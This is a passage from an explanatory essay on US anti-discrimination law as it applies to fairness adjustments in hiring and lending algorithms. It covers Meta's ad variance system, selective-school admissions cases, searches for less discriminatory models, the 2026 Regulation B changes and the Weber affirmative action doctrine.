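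This weakens the defence of measure 2 in two ways. The argument that identical files get identical scores is much less persuasive if files differ mainly in traits that reveal sex or race. And if the penalty makes the model raise scores for something irrelevant to the job, the employer can no longer say that it removed bias and will struggle to show that the new model is job-related.

The experiment does not prove that measure 2 is disparate treatment. The measure hurts the experienced woman with short hair and helps the inexperienced man with long hair, so sex does not decide individual results. That may help an employer in court, but it is a weakness of the method.

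An employer can reduce the problem by giving the model only features with independent evidence of relevance to the job. The penalty can then shift weight among legitimate qualifications, but it cannot reward hair length. This also limits how far the gap can shrink. The employer should also look at the people whose results change, as Lipton and colleagues did with the admissions data. If they have little in common except traits that predict group membership, the model is probably using those traits in place of the protected attribute. This check is still needed despite the favourable results Hickman and colleagues reported in 2024, because a model can keep its average validity while making odd decisions about individuals.

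Lipton and colleagues propose separate cutoffs for each group. They prove that, for a given level of parity, separate cutoffs are at least as accurate as any model that is blind to group membership. Separate cutoffs also preserve the ranking within each group. On the admissions data, the model trained for parity raised women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cutoffs raised it to about 100% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But separate cutoffs are measure 3, so the method that performs best on these criteria is also the one employers have the most trouble defending legally.

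### Correcting biased records with causal methods

Discrimination statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, which is a causal idea. Xiang, who co-wrote *Affirmative Algorithms*, therefore suggests that designers estimate how much of a gap between groups was caused by past discrimination and remove only that part.

Her example is a company whose managers promoted women less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience. Suppose they promoted 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women with comparable files. The company first builds a model of how managers decided about men. It then applies that model to the women's files and estimates that about 40 of them would have been promoted under the same standard. Finally, it corrects the women's records and trains its promotion model on the corrected data. The new model does not need a candidate's sex as an input.

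Xiang's method gives the employer a better reason than a training penalty does, because it applies the men's standard to women and does not correct any gap that remains, whereas the penalty reduces the gap whatever caused it. The method resembles Kim's example of dropping unfair ratings, except that the employer rewrites records, and only for one sex.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe how managers would have treated the same woman if she had been a man. The estimate depends on the files containing everything relevant to promotion. If the men more often had a skill that the company never recorded, the model would count that difference as bias and overcorrect.

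The designer must also decide which comparison to make. One option is to ask whether a woman would have been promoted if her managers had perceived her as a man, which isolates the managers' bias. Another is to ask what would have happened if she had been born male, but that brings in her education and whole career and is nearly impossible to answer. Some scholars doubt that anyone can vary race or sex while holding everything else constant.

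Xiang accepts that causal claims are hard to prove without experiments, but argues that the method makes designers state their assumptions, which a court can then examine, and that courts already hear statistical evidence about the causes of pay and hiring gaps. This is an advantage over a penalty whose strength the developer picked by trial and error. But the method suits employers with good records and a bias they can locate. It offers little to an employer whose gap comes from unequal schooling, and an employer may hesitate to document its own past discrimination in such detail.

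### Meta's housing advertisements

The best-documented large system of this kind is the Variance Reduction System for advertisements, which Meta agreed to build in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. The department had sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act because its software showed housing ads to some groups more than others, even when advertisers had not asked for that.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. The target for each ad is its eligible audience, the recently active users who fit the advertiser's criteria. Meta works out each group's share of all the ad views that this audience received in the past 30 days, and compares it with the group's share of views of the particular ad. The *variance* is half the sum of the differences. If men and women should each receive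 50% of the views but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is

½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

or 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not ask for race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and postcode to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

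When a user opens the app, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Each ad's value is

bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

The new system multiplies an ad's bid to make the ad more or less likely to win. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, a response chance of 2% and a quality score of 0.1. Its value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.3. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the value to 0.4, and the ad now beats a rival at 0.35. A machine learning module chooses whether to adjust the bid up or down. It receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's own race or sex.

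The settlement sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay within each variance limit over a four-month period:

| Variance limit | Ads with 300 or more views | Ads with 1,000 or more views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These are targets, and an outside reviewer paid by Meta checks them using Meta's own figures. Imana and colleagues ran an independent test by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on for that ad. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. They had to estimate the target shares from the average of the adjusted ads, which makes the system look somewhat better than it is. But the change was large. Black users received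 60–65% of the views of an ad for a hair product without the system and 43–44% with it.

On average, however, the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it. The targets also count views instead of people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it had much less effect there. When the same ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, it still went 55–60% to Black users.

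Meta measures its system's results by estimated race and trains a module to even them out, but the module does not receive a user's race when it adjusts a bid. Harned and Wallach would presumably approve of this design. Yet the summary of the user that the module receives may contain plenty of information that correlates with race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is no different from using protected attributes directly.

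The settlement shows that in 2022, the Justice Department was willing to require such a design. It is weak evidence that the design is lawful, because no court had to decide whether adjusting bids this way is disparate treatment. Copying the design in hiring would also be risky. Meta corrects an ad's audience while the ad is running, and a user who misses one view of an ad has not lost a result she had earned. An employer that adjusted applicants' scores during a hiring round until the pass rates matched would be pursuing proportional results, reacting to current applicants' race and possibly altering test scores, even if its model never used any individual's race.

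## Neutral changes chosen for their effect on group outcomes

Measure 1 applies the same model and cutoff to every applicant. But the employer found the useless feature because it was looking for a way to raise group B's pass rate. US courts disagree about whether such a motive can make a neutral rule discriminatory. In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on part of the question.

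### "Because of", not "in spite of"

The usual test for a discriminatory purpose comes from the Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney had worked for the state for 12 years and had passed several exams for better jobs. State law put every qualified veteran ahead of every qualified non-veteran, so she ranked below male veterans with lower scores. More than 98% of those eligible for the preference were men.

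The Supreme Court upheld the law, even though the legislature must have known that the preference would hurt women. The Court explained that discriminatory purpose means choosing an action at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm.

*Feeney* was a fairly easy case for this test because the state's goal had nothing to do with sex. An employer that wants to narrow the gap between groups A and B can't describe its goal without mentioning the groups. The question is then whether wanting to help group B amounts to wanting to hurt group A.

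*Feeney* interprets the Constitution, but Title VII disparate treatment claims also depend on why the employer acted, so private employers have reason to care about the distinction.

### What Inclusive Communities allowed

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a non-profit complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in Black city neighbourhoods and too few to projects in white suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

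Justice Kennedy, who had also written *Ricci*, limited those claims so that they would not push defendants towards quotas. The claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused a statistical imbalance, not just that it exists. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) quotes his explanation that this protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". (Kim here is Yunsieg Kim, not the Pauline Kim of earlier sections.) A defendant may also keep a policy that it needs for a valid purpose.

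Kennedy added that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to foster diversity. Employers who adjust their models like to rely on this remark, and it suggests that a racial goal doesn't automatically make a neutral method unlawful. But nobody in the case challenged such a method, so the Court didn't need to define the limits of that permission.

### New admissions rules at a Virginia high school

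Two disputes over selective schools tested that permission. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ) used to choose its pupils largely by standardised tests. In October 2020 the local school board voted to drop the tests, and in December it adopted a new admissions policy. The policy reserved places for each public middle school in the area, equal to 1.5% of the school's eighth grade. These accounted for about 450 of the 550 places, and the remaining applicants competed for the rest. Evaluators considered grades, essays and factors such as low family income, but did not see applicants' names or race.

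Asian American students received 54.36% of the offers in the first year of the new policy, down from between 65% and 75% in earlier years. They received 56 fewer offers even though the class had grown by 64 places. A group of parents sued, and the trial court ruled for them after reading board members' messages about the school's racial make-up.

The Fourth Circuit's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023) reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The majority compared each group's share of the offers with its share of the applications:

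| Group | Share of applications | Share of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 48.59% | 54.36% |
| White | 23.86% | 22.36% |
| Hispanic | 10.95% | 11.27% |
| Black | 10% | 7.9% |
| Multiracial or other | 6.6% | 4.91% |

The majority found no adverse impact on Asian American applicants because they still did better than any other group. It refused to use earlier years as the baseline because that would turn the old policy's results into an "immutable quota". Even under the new policy, Black applicants received offers at about 71% of the rate for Asian American applicants, low enough that an employer would fail the four-fifths rule.

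The majority also found no discriminatory purpose. Even if the board wanted more Black and Hispanic pupils, it pursued that goal by race-neutral means, which the Supreme Court had repeatedly declined to treat as suspect. Under *Feeney*, the foreseeable effect on Asian American applicants did not show that the board wanted to harm them.

Judge Toby Heytens added in a concurrence that the Supreme Court had spent decades telling officials to try race-neutral methods before racial ones, and that declaring those methods presumptively unlawful too would be a "judicial bait-and-switch". This is a good argument that such a ruling would be unfair to officials who followed the Court's advice. It is less decisive as a reading of the Constitution, because the advice always assumed that the neutral method was not itself a cover for discrimination.

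Heytens also relied on the fact that the board had rejected every plan that came with racial projections and chosen one whose effects the superintendent said he could not model. That won't help many software developers. A developer who compares candidate models by their results for each group knows those effects almost exactly and chooses based on them. The judgment supports the developer's general position, but the developer's motive would be much easier to prove than the board's.

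### The argument against "balancing down"

The Supreme Court declined to review *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* in February 2024. Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justice Thomas (Alito, 2024). He objected that each Asian American applicant had a smaller chance of admission than before, while applicants from other groups had a better one. In his view, that is an adverse impact no matter how well the group still does overall.

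He gave the example of a high school where 15% of pupils are black but 10 of the 12 basketball players are. The principal tells the coach that there are too many black players. The coach admits that replacing them will hurt the team, but invents a neutral reason and drops five of the black players. The team is now about 42% black, still well above 15%. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, the five players would have no claim.

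This is a convincing objection to the majority's treatment of impact. The five players lost their places because of their race, and the success of the black players who stayed on the team does not help them. A court can address the majority's legitimate worry about freezing old policies when it considers purpose, because a fall in one group's share does not make a policy change unlawful if the school had an innocent reason for it.

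The example is less helpful on the question of purpose, because its principal wants fewer black players and says so. The Fourth Circuit found no comparable statement by a TJ board member about Asian American pupils. Judge Allison Rushing dissented. She thought the evidence showed that the board had set out to change the school's racial composition in exactly the way it did.

There is also an arithmetical argument for the parents. Shares of a class add up to 100%, so a board cannot raise one group's share without lowering another's. If it aims to do the first, it may seem artificial to say that it didn't aim to do the second. But the argument applies equally to a school that advertises more widely to attract Black applicants. That also lowers other groups' expected share, and few people would call it discrimination against them.

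### Boston, and the split between courts

Boston's three selective exam schools used to admit pupils by grades, a standardised test and the pupils' own preferences. For 2021–22 the city filled 20% of the places with the pupils who had the best grades citywide. It divided the rest among zip codes in proportion to their school-age population, ranked pupils by grades within each zip code, and let pupils from poorer zip codes choose first. The share of Black pupils rose from 14% to 23% and that of Latino pupils from 21% to 23%. The share of White pupils fell from 40% to 31% and that of Asian pupils from 21% to 18%.

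The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, upheld Boston's temporary exam school admission plan in December 2023. CommonWealth Beacon quotes the court as finding "no evidence of a relevant disparate impact" and concluding that an intent to reduce racial disparities was not enough to invalidate the plan. Vaznis reports in *Appeals court upholds legality of Boston's temporary exam school admission policy* that the court saw nothing unconstitutional in a neutral plan that had racial diversity as one of its goals.

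The evidence of motive was uglier than in Virginia. Two committee members had exchanged hostile text messages about white residents of one neighbourhood, and the chairman had mocked the names of speakers who appeared to be of Asian descent. All three later resigned. The parties disputed whether the texts belonged in the case.

The Supreme Court also declined to hear *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence Corp. v. The School Committee* (Gorsuch and Alito, 2024). Alito argued that a claimant should not have to prove harm to a whole group if there is direct evidence of a racial purpose, and he described the plan as racial balancing by another name. Gorsuch agreed that the Court should not take the case, since Boston had already replaced the plan, but he shared Alito's concerns. Counting Thomas, three justices doubt the appeals courts' approach.

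The Third Circuit moved closer to their view in February 2026. Philadelphia had guaranteed places at four selective high schools to qualified applicants from six zip codes. The official whose office picked the zip codes said that she had looked only at how many pupils from each had gone to the schools. But the district had also announced a target that Black and Hispanic pupils make up at least 52% of the eighth graders who qualified for selective schools, up from 33.8%. Hardiman (2026), in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, held that a reasonable factfinder could conclude that the policy was discriminatory in both purpose and impact, and sent the case back. The law firm Ogletree points out that the court did not hold the policy unconstitutional.

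The zip codes in Philadelphia resemble the output of a neutral calculation that somebody ordered for a racial reason. A court that looked only at the official who did the calculation would find nothing wrong, but the Third Circuit also looked at why the district wanted it. An employer is therefore unlikely to get much protection from its software engineer's ignorance of its diversity targets.

The pending Supreme Court case comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents are challenging admissions to four selective middle schools. Qualified pupils enter a lottery, but pupils at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher test scores to qualify. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*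 (2026), the justices will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm. In their petition, AFEF (2026), the parents say the disagreement between the appeals courts is deepening.

A ruling for the parents would make it easier for courts to reach the question of purpose in such cases. But it might not settle what counts as a bad purpose, which matters more for algorithms.

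### Measure 1 under both views

Under measure 1, group A's pass rate falls from 40% to 39% and group B's rises from 25% to 33%. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, group A has suffered no adverse impact, because it still has a higher pass rate than group B. Under Alito's approach, group A has suffered an adverse impact, because its members' chances fell while group B's rose.

That difference could decide whether a constitutional claim against a city employer survives. A private employer has less to gain from the Fourth Circuit's approach because Title VII protects individuals. A rejected applicant who can prove that she lost her pass because of her race does not also need to prove that her group did badly.

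The answer then depends on purpose, and measure 1 is in a better position than the schools were. The basketball coach admitted that his change would hurt the team, whereas the employer in the example loses nothing, because the feature did not help predict good work. The four people in group A who no longer pass had not earned their advantage, which came from an accident in old data.

An opponent can fairly object that the employer would never have looked for the accident if it had favoured group B. A practical test is whether the employer would also have removed a useless feature that lowered group A's scores, had the same search found one. If so, it is correcting errors and used the group figures only to find them. If it would have kept that feature because removing it would widen the gap, its real aim is a particular balance between the groups, and the case starts to resemble Alito's example.

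Employers can make the honest answer easier to prove by deciding in advance to remove every feature that fails a test of usefulness, whichever group benefits. Written targets such as Philadelphia's make it harder to prove, and so would an email saying that too many people in group A had passed, even if the resulting change was technically justified.

All this assumes that the employer makes the change before it scores anyone, as in the design-stage passage in *Ricci*.

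### How a search for a less discriminatory model works

Measure 1 compares two models, but in practice a developer may compare hundreds, because several models can perform equally well while selecting different people, as Pauline Kim pointed out. Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*. When it occurs, the developer can reduce a disparity without losing much accuracy.

A typical search runs like this:

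1. The developer fixes the outcome to predict, the measure of error and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.
2. It trains many candidates, for example by dropping features, changing the training settings or adding a penalty on disparity.
3. It measures each candidate's error and group disparity on people whose records it did not use for training.
4. It discards the candidates that are too inaccurate and picks the one with the smallest disparity among the rest.
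5. It checks the winner once on a further set of records that played no part in the choice.

In symbols, if E(m) is the error of model m, D(m) its disparity, E₀ the error of the original model and ε the acceptable loss, the developer looks for the model with the smallest D(m) for which

E(m) ≤ E₀ + ε

The choice of ε can determine which measure an employer must use. Suppose the example employer's original model is correct for 80% of past employees. Measure 1 is also correct for 80% and has a ratio of 0.85, while measure 2 is correct for 79.5% and has a ratio of 0.89. If ε is zero, the employer must choose measure 1, but if ε is half a percentage point, it must choose measure 2. Title VII refers to business necessity and alternative practices but doesn't set a value for ε.

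Kim and Eisler argue that this part of a disparate impact claim is easier when the decision-maker is software rather than a person. A claimant can run a model on a large population, change one input, and run it again, but nobody can rerun a manager's judgement, which varies with mood and fatigue. Kim and Eisler cite a study that tested language models on about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over software that screens job applicants, a federal court described the system as a "unified policy", which helps claimants who must identify a particular practice.

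Their argument is persuasive about what is technically possible. In practice, claimants usually lack access to the model and the data, as Kim and Eisler accept, so only the employer can run the search.

### How far a search can go

A model cannot be perfectly accurate and also pass two groups at equal rates if the share of people who would do the job well differs between them. If 50 of 100 people in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second would do the job well, a perfect model passes exactly those people, and the ratio of the two pass rates is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Any model that passes equal numbers from both groups, such as 40 from each, must make at least 20 mistakes.

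But 20 mistakes in 200 is an error rate of only 10%, and most hiring models do much worse. A model that is wrong about 20% of people may have plenty of room to become fairer, more accurate or both before it reaches the limit. The limit also assumes that the records of who did well are accurate.

Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas studied such limits in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). They found that guaranteeing the best alternative can be computationally infeasible, but that a developer who accepts an approximate answer can often find one. They also showed why a claimant can't rely only on a model that performs better on old data. Once everyone's outcomes are known, it is easy to construct a rule that looks both fairer and more accurate but may be worthless for new applicants. They conclude that the law needs some standard of reasonableness as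 well as a formula.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, presents a method for determining whether a less discriminatory alternative exists among linear models, which add up weighted features. The method either finds a less discriminatory model that meets the lender's performance requirements or certifies that no such linear model exists. The researchers applied it to real consumer finance data and found cases of avoidable disparity. A certificate would be valuable to a defendant, but it covers only the type of model and the features the researchers allowed.

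### Gains that disappear on new data

Searching through many models creates a statistical problem, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the example employer tests 100 candidates on a group B sample of 200 people. Every candidate would really pass 25% of group B in the long run. Because the sample is small, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

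If the candidates' errors were independent, the luckiest of the 100 would come out about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, at nearly 33%. With group A at 40%, its ratio would be about 0.82. The employer would think it had satisfied the four-fifths rule, but the ratio would fall back to 0.625 with the next round of applicants.

Real candidates resemble each other and are tested on the same sample, so their errors are not independent and the illusion is usually smaller. But it is still a serious risk for small groups. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall (2024) call the general problem, which can happen without dishonesty, *D-hacking*, by analogy with researchers who try many analyses and report the one that looks significant.

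Step 5 of the search solves this with a final check on records that the developer has not used before. Those records stop being a fair test if the developer dislikes the result and resumes searching. Measuring the gap again after real applicants arrive is also sensible, because their qualifications may differ from those of past employees.

Some gains do hold up. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), Eric Auerbach and colleagues proposed a statistical test that uses separate data to find an alternative and to evaluate it. They applied it to the health care algorithm that had underestimated Black patients' needs, and rejected the hypothesis that reducing its disparate impact would necessarily make it less accurate. This is good evidence about one unusually flawed algorithm, but an employer can't infer from it how much a carefully designed model could improve.

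### Searches in lending

Lenders have more experience with these searches than employers do. They usually can't ask applicants for personal loans about their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Meta does for advertisements. They then compare approval rates and prices between the estimated groups. The older way to search is to remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. Newer software automatically trains many versions of the model and plots their accuracy against the disparity between groups.

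Errors in the estimates of race make the results of a search less reliable. A model that approves more people whose surname and postcode suggest that they are Black will appear to have improved, even if some of them are not Black.

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, reported that some credit card lenders used models with more than 1,000 input variables. Its staff had used freely available software to search for alternatives and in some cases found models with smaller disparities and comparable accuracy, which suggests that the lenders had not searched thoroughly.

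The best-known independent review concerned Upstart, an online lending platform whose model considered applicants' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, submitted hypothetical applications that were identical except for the university attended. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model.

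The monitor found a meaningful gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants and looked for alternative models that would narrow it. Its final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse between the two sides over how much predictive accuracy Upstart should be willing to lose, and therefore over whether a less discriminatory model was a viable replacement.

This dispute was about ε, the amount of accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model. One reasonable answer is to accept any alternative whose accuracy is within the margin of error of the existing model's, since the lender can't be confident that it is worse. But that margin depends on the size of the test sample, so a large lender with millions of records could reject an alternative over a trivial loss, while a small lender would have to accept a bigger one. Losses could also add up over repeated searches, with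 each new model slightly less accurate than the last. It would be better to express the loss in money and ask whether the lender would normally care about that amount. A lender that tolerates similar losses to get a simpler model has little reason to refuse them for a fairer one.

### Regulation B in late 2026

The federal incentive to run these searches has since become much weaker. Regulation B is the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending. For decades it recognised an "effects test", the basis for disparate impact claims. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing the test. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the agency's position is that ECOA does not authorise disparate impact liability at all.

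The rule took effect on 21 July. It is still unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Mortgage lenders face a further risk because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and *Inclusive Communities* allows disparate impact claims under that Act. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against disparate impact liability cannot overrule that decision.

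The new rule also restricts *special purpose credit programmes*, through which lenders may offer credit to disadvantaged groups on terms that would otherwise count as discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. A critical account, NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, says this practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

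Lenders that want to reduce disparities therefore have to rely more on neutral searches, just as they lose one of the best explanations for running them. Previously, a lender could say it compared models by race to comply with Regulation B. If a rejected white applicant sues now, a personal loan company will have to show it was looking for unnecessary barriers to credit. That explanation is believable if the new model is as accurate as the old one, but much less so if the lender gave up accuracy to reach a target.

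## Affirmative action as a legal justification in the US

Since measures 3, 4 and 5 make some results depend on group membership, an employer needs a justification for using them. The Supreme Court has let employers defend some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII, and it has let governments use race to remedy their own past discrimination. Legal scholars have used each of these exceptions to defend algorithmic affirmative action, but both defences have weakened since 2023.

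### Weber and Johnson

In the early 1970s, only 5 of the 273 skilled craftworkers at a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana were black, although black people made up about 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser agreed with the steelworkers' union to train its own production workers for craft jobs and to reserve half of the training places for black workers until their share of the craft jobs roughly matched their share of the local workforce. Within each racial group, the most senior workers got the places. Several white workers lost places to black workers with less seniority, and one of them, Brian Weber, sued.

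In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled 5–2 against Weber. The majority admitted that his literal reading of Title VII had some force. But it relied on the statute's "spirit", which was to open up jobs from which employers and unions had long excluded black workers.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended the exception to sex and to public employers. The transport agency of Santa Clara County, California, had 238 skilled craft workers, none of them women. It expected 55 openings and aimed to fill three with women. Paul Johnson scored 75 in the interview for a dispatcher's job and Diane Joyce scored 73. Everyone above 70 was eligible, and the agency chose Joyce, counting her sex as one factor in her favour. The Supreme Court upheld the choice by six votes to three. Johnson had not raised a constitutional claim, so the Court decided only what Title VII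 allows.

Bent takes three conditions for a valid plan from these cases:

1. There is a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category.
2. The plan does not unnecessarily harm other workers, for instance by dismissing them or completely barring their advancement.
3. The plan is temporary, at least if it sets aside a specific number of jobs. An employer may use it to reach a balanced workforce but not to maintain one.

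If a job needs special training, the relevant comparison is between the employer's staff and the qualified people in the labour market. The employer does not have to show that it discriminated in the past. In *Johnson*, the majority upheld the plan even though the agency had no past discrimination to remedy, which is partly why Justice Scalia dissented. Nelson, in *A Primer on Remedial Workplace Affirmative Action*, thinks the employer must show a specific, local history of discrimination, but he takes that requirement from constitutional law. He has better support for his claims that a wish for diversity is not enough under Title VII and that the Title VII test is the same for race and sex.

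Once an employer cites an affirmative action plan as the reason for its decision, the rejected applicant bears the burden of proving that the plan is invalid.

### Why Ricci did not end this defence

The *Ricci* defence requires strong evidence that the employer would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An employer with a valid affirmative action plan needs no such evidence. It can adopt a plan because its workforce is badly unbalanced, even if its selection process is lawful.

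Kennedy did not apply *Weber* or *Johnson* in *Ricci*, which left some doubt about whether they were still good law. In *Shea v. Kerry* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that they were. William Shea, a white diplomat, unsuccessfully challenged a State Department plan from the early 1990s that had made it easier for minority candidates to join the Foreign Service above entry level. The court applied *Weber* and *Johnson* because the department had acted to open up jobs and break down old patterns of segregation, and had not changed the outcome of a selection process to avoid disparate impact liability.

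*Brennan* made the timing of an employer's action important, and *Shea* later made its purpose important. For a hiring model, these two factors can easily conflict. If an employer adopts measure 3 before anyone applies because tests show that the model's ratio will be 0.625, the timing suggests an affirmative action plan, but the purpose looks more like avoiding a disparate impact claim. The employer would have a stronger defense if it could show a shortage of group B in its workforce and had set a goal for correcting it.

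### Bent's defence from voluntary plans

Bent imagines an employer that builds a race-aware fairness constraint into a hiring model because the unconstrained model would select too few minority applicants. His argument has five premises:

1. The constraint takes race into account, so the employer needs a justification. *Ricci* probably won't supply one, because the unconstrained model is arguably job-related and the constrained one less accurate.
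2. A constraint that the employer adopts in advance, for the benefit of a whole group, is an affirmative action plan.
3. The employer has a sufficient imbalance to correct.
4. The constraint does not unnecessarily harm other applicants, because race is only one part of the model and nobody is barred from the job.
5. The employer will keep checking whether it still needs the constraint.

No one disputes that measures 3, 4 and 5 need a justification. A constraint could plausibly be part of an affirmative action plan, since the Supreme Court has never defined that term. But courts expect a plan to contain more than the constraint itself. In *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, Bove (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that a valid plan must find a racial imbalance, explain the basis for that finding, set a goal for correcting the imbalance, and include some standards for reaching that goal.

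The imbalance is the hardest part to show because *Weber* and *Johnson* concern an employer's current workforce, while an audit of a hiring model concerns applicants. In the example, group B makes up a third of the 600 applicants. If it also makes up a third of the employer's current staff in that job, there is no manifest imbalance, even though the original model's pass-rate ratio is 0.625. But group B gets 50 of the 210 passes, or 24%, so an imbalance may develop as the employer hires more people.

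Bent therefore proposes changing the doctrine so that an employer could act in advance if the unconstrained model would probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate impact claim, whether or not the employer had a defence to that claim. This makes sense as policy, because an employer should not have to wait for its model to segregate the workforce. But his best official support was the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which the agency rescinded in June 2026. Without them, this part of his argument is a proposal that courts would have to adopt.

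His claim about harm is fairly strong for hiring. A rejected applicant loses an opportunity, while a dismissed employee loses a job she already has, which courts have been much less willing to accept. In Minneapolis, for example, the school district agreed after a 2022 teachers' strike to protect teachers of colour from layoffs. A federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, dismissed the Justice Department's lawsuit over the policy on procedural grounds in August 2026. But *Judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit over Minneapolis protections for teachers of color* (Dernbach, 2026) reports that Schiltz had "grave doubts" about the policy's legality.

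If a fairness constraint is flexible, regular checks may satisfy the requirement that an affirmative action plan be temporary. Bent accepts that a constraint requiring equal pass rates may need an explicit end.

### The challenge to Weber

No court had overturned *Weber* by early December 2026, but the federal government is trying to get the Supreme Court to do so. In January, the Justice Department sued Minnesota over a policy that requires state agencies to consider affirmative action goals when they hire. A panel of three judges is hearing the case, *United States v. State of Minnesota* (Martire and Hefter, 2026), and Title VII allows an appeal from such a panel directly to the Supreme Court. The department amended its complaint in September, and the court will hear Minnesota's motion to dismiss on 16 March 2027.

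The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its complaint that Title VII's text contains no exception for affirmative action, and that the *Weber* majority therefore appealed to the statute's spirit. In *United States Department of Justice Files Lawsuit Against Minnesota’s Affirmative Action*, the department adds that staffing is a "zero-sum game", so preferring one person means discriminating against another. Dorsey's *DOJ Sues MN Over Affirmative Action* explains that the government can win only if a court, most likely the Supreme Court, discards *Weber*. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026) reads the EEOC's new enforcement plan as foreshadowing an effort to reverse both *Weber* and *Johnson*.

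The textual argument against *Weber* is strong. The Court decided *Weber* when it was more willing to put a statute's purpose above its words, and *Bostock* shows how closely the current justices follow Title VII's text. The best argument for keeping *Weber* is that Congress has left the rule in place for decades. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it provided that the amendments did not affect lawful affirmative action. That clause does not define which plans are lawful, but Congress wrote it knowing that the Court had approved some.

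*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) makes affirmative action easier to challenge without overruling any precedent. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said she had lost out at work to gay colleagues. The Denver Gazette (2025) reports that the lower court had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An applicant from group A therefore starts her case like anyone else, but *Ames* did not decide whether a valid affirmative action plan would defeat her claim. The Court's emphasis on the individual suggests that *Weber* may be at risk.

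The Third Circuit applied *Ames* to New Jersey's discrimination law in *Massey* in March 2026. Bergenfield's council had made Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain, chief of police instead of Christopher Massey, the white deputy chief. Council members admitted that they had considered race, and one testified that Rabboh would be a better chief partly because "he's a minority". The court held that a bare preference for diversity is not a lawful reason for an employment decision and sent Massey's state-law discrimination claim to trial.

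The affirmative action defence still exists, but the council could not rely on it because its policy lacked the basic elements of a plan. Bove quoted *Shea*'s statement that courts treat a valid plan as non-discriminatory. Bent's basic strategy therefore remains available after both *Ames* and *Massey*, but an employer cannot invent the plan after being sued.

### What the Constitution allows

A city that uses race in hiring must also satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989) shows how demanding this test is. Richmond, Virginia, required its building contractors to give at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned subcontractors. Half of the city's residents were black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years.

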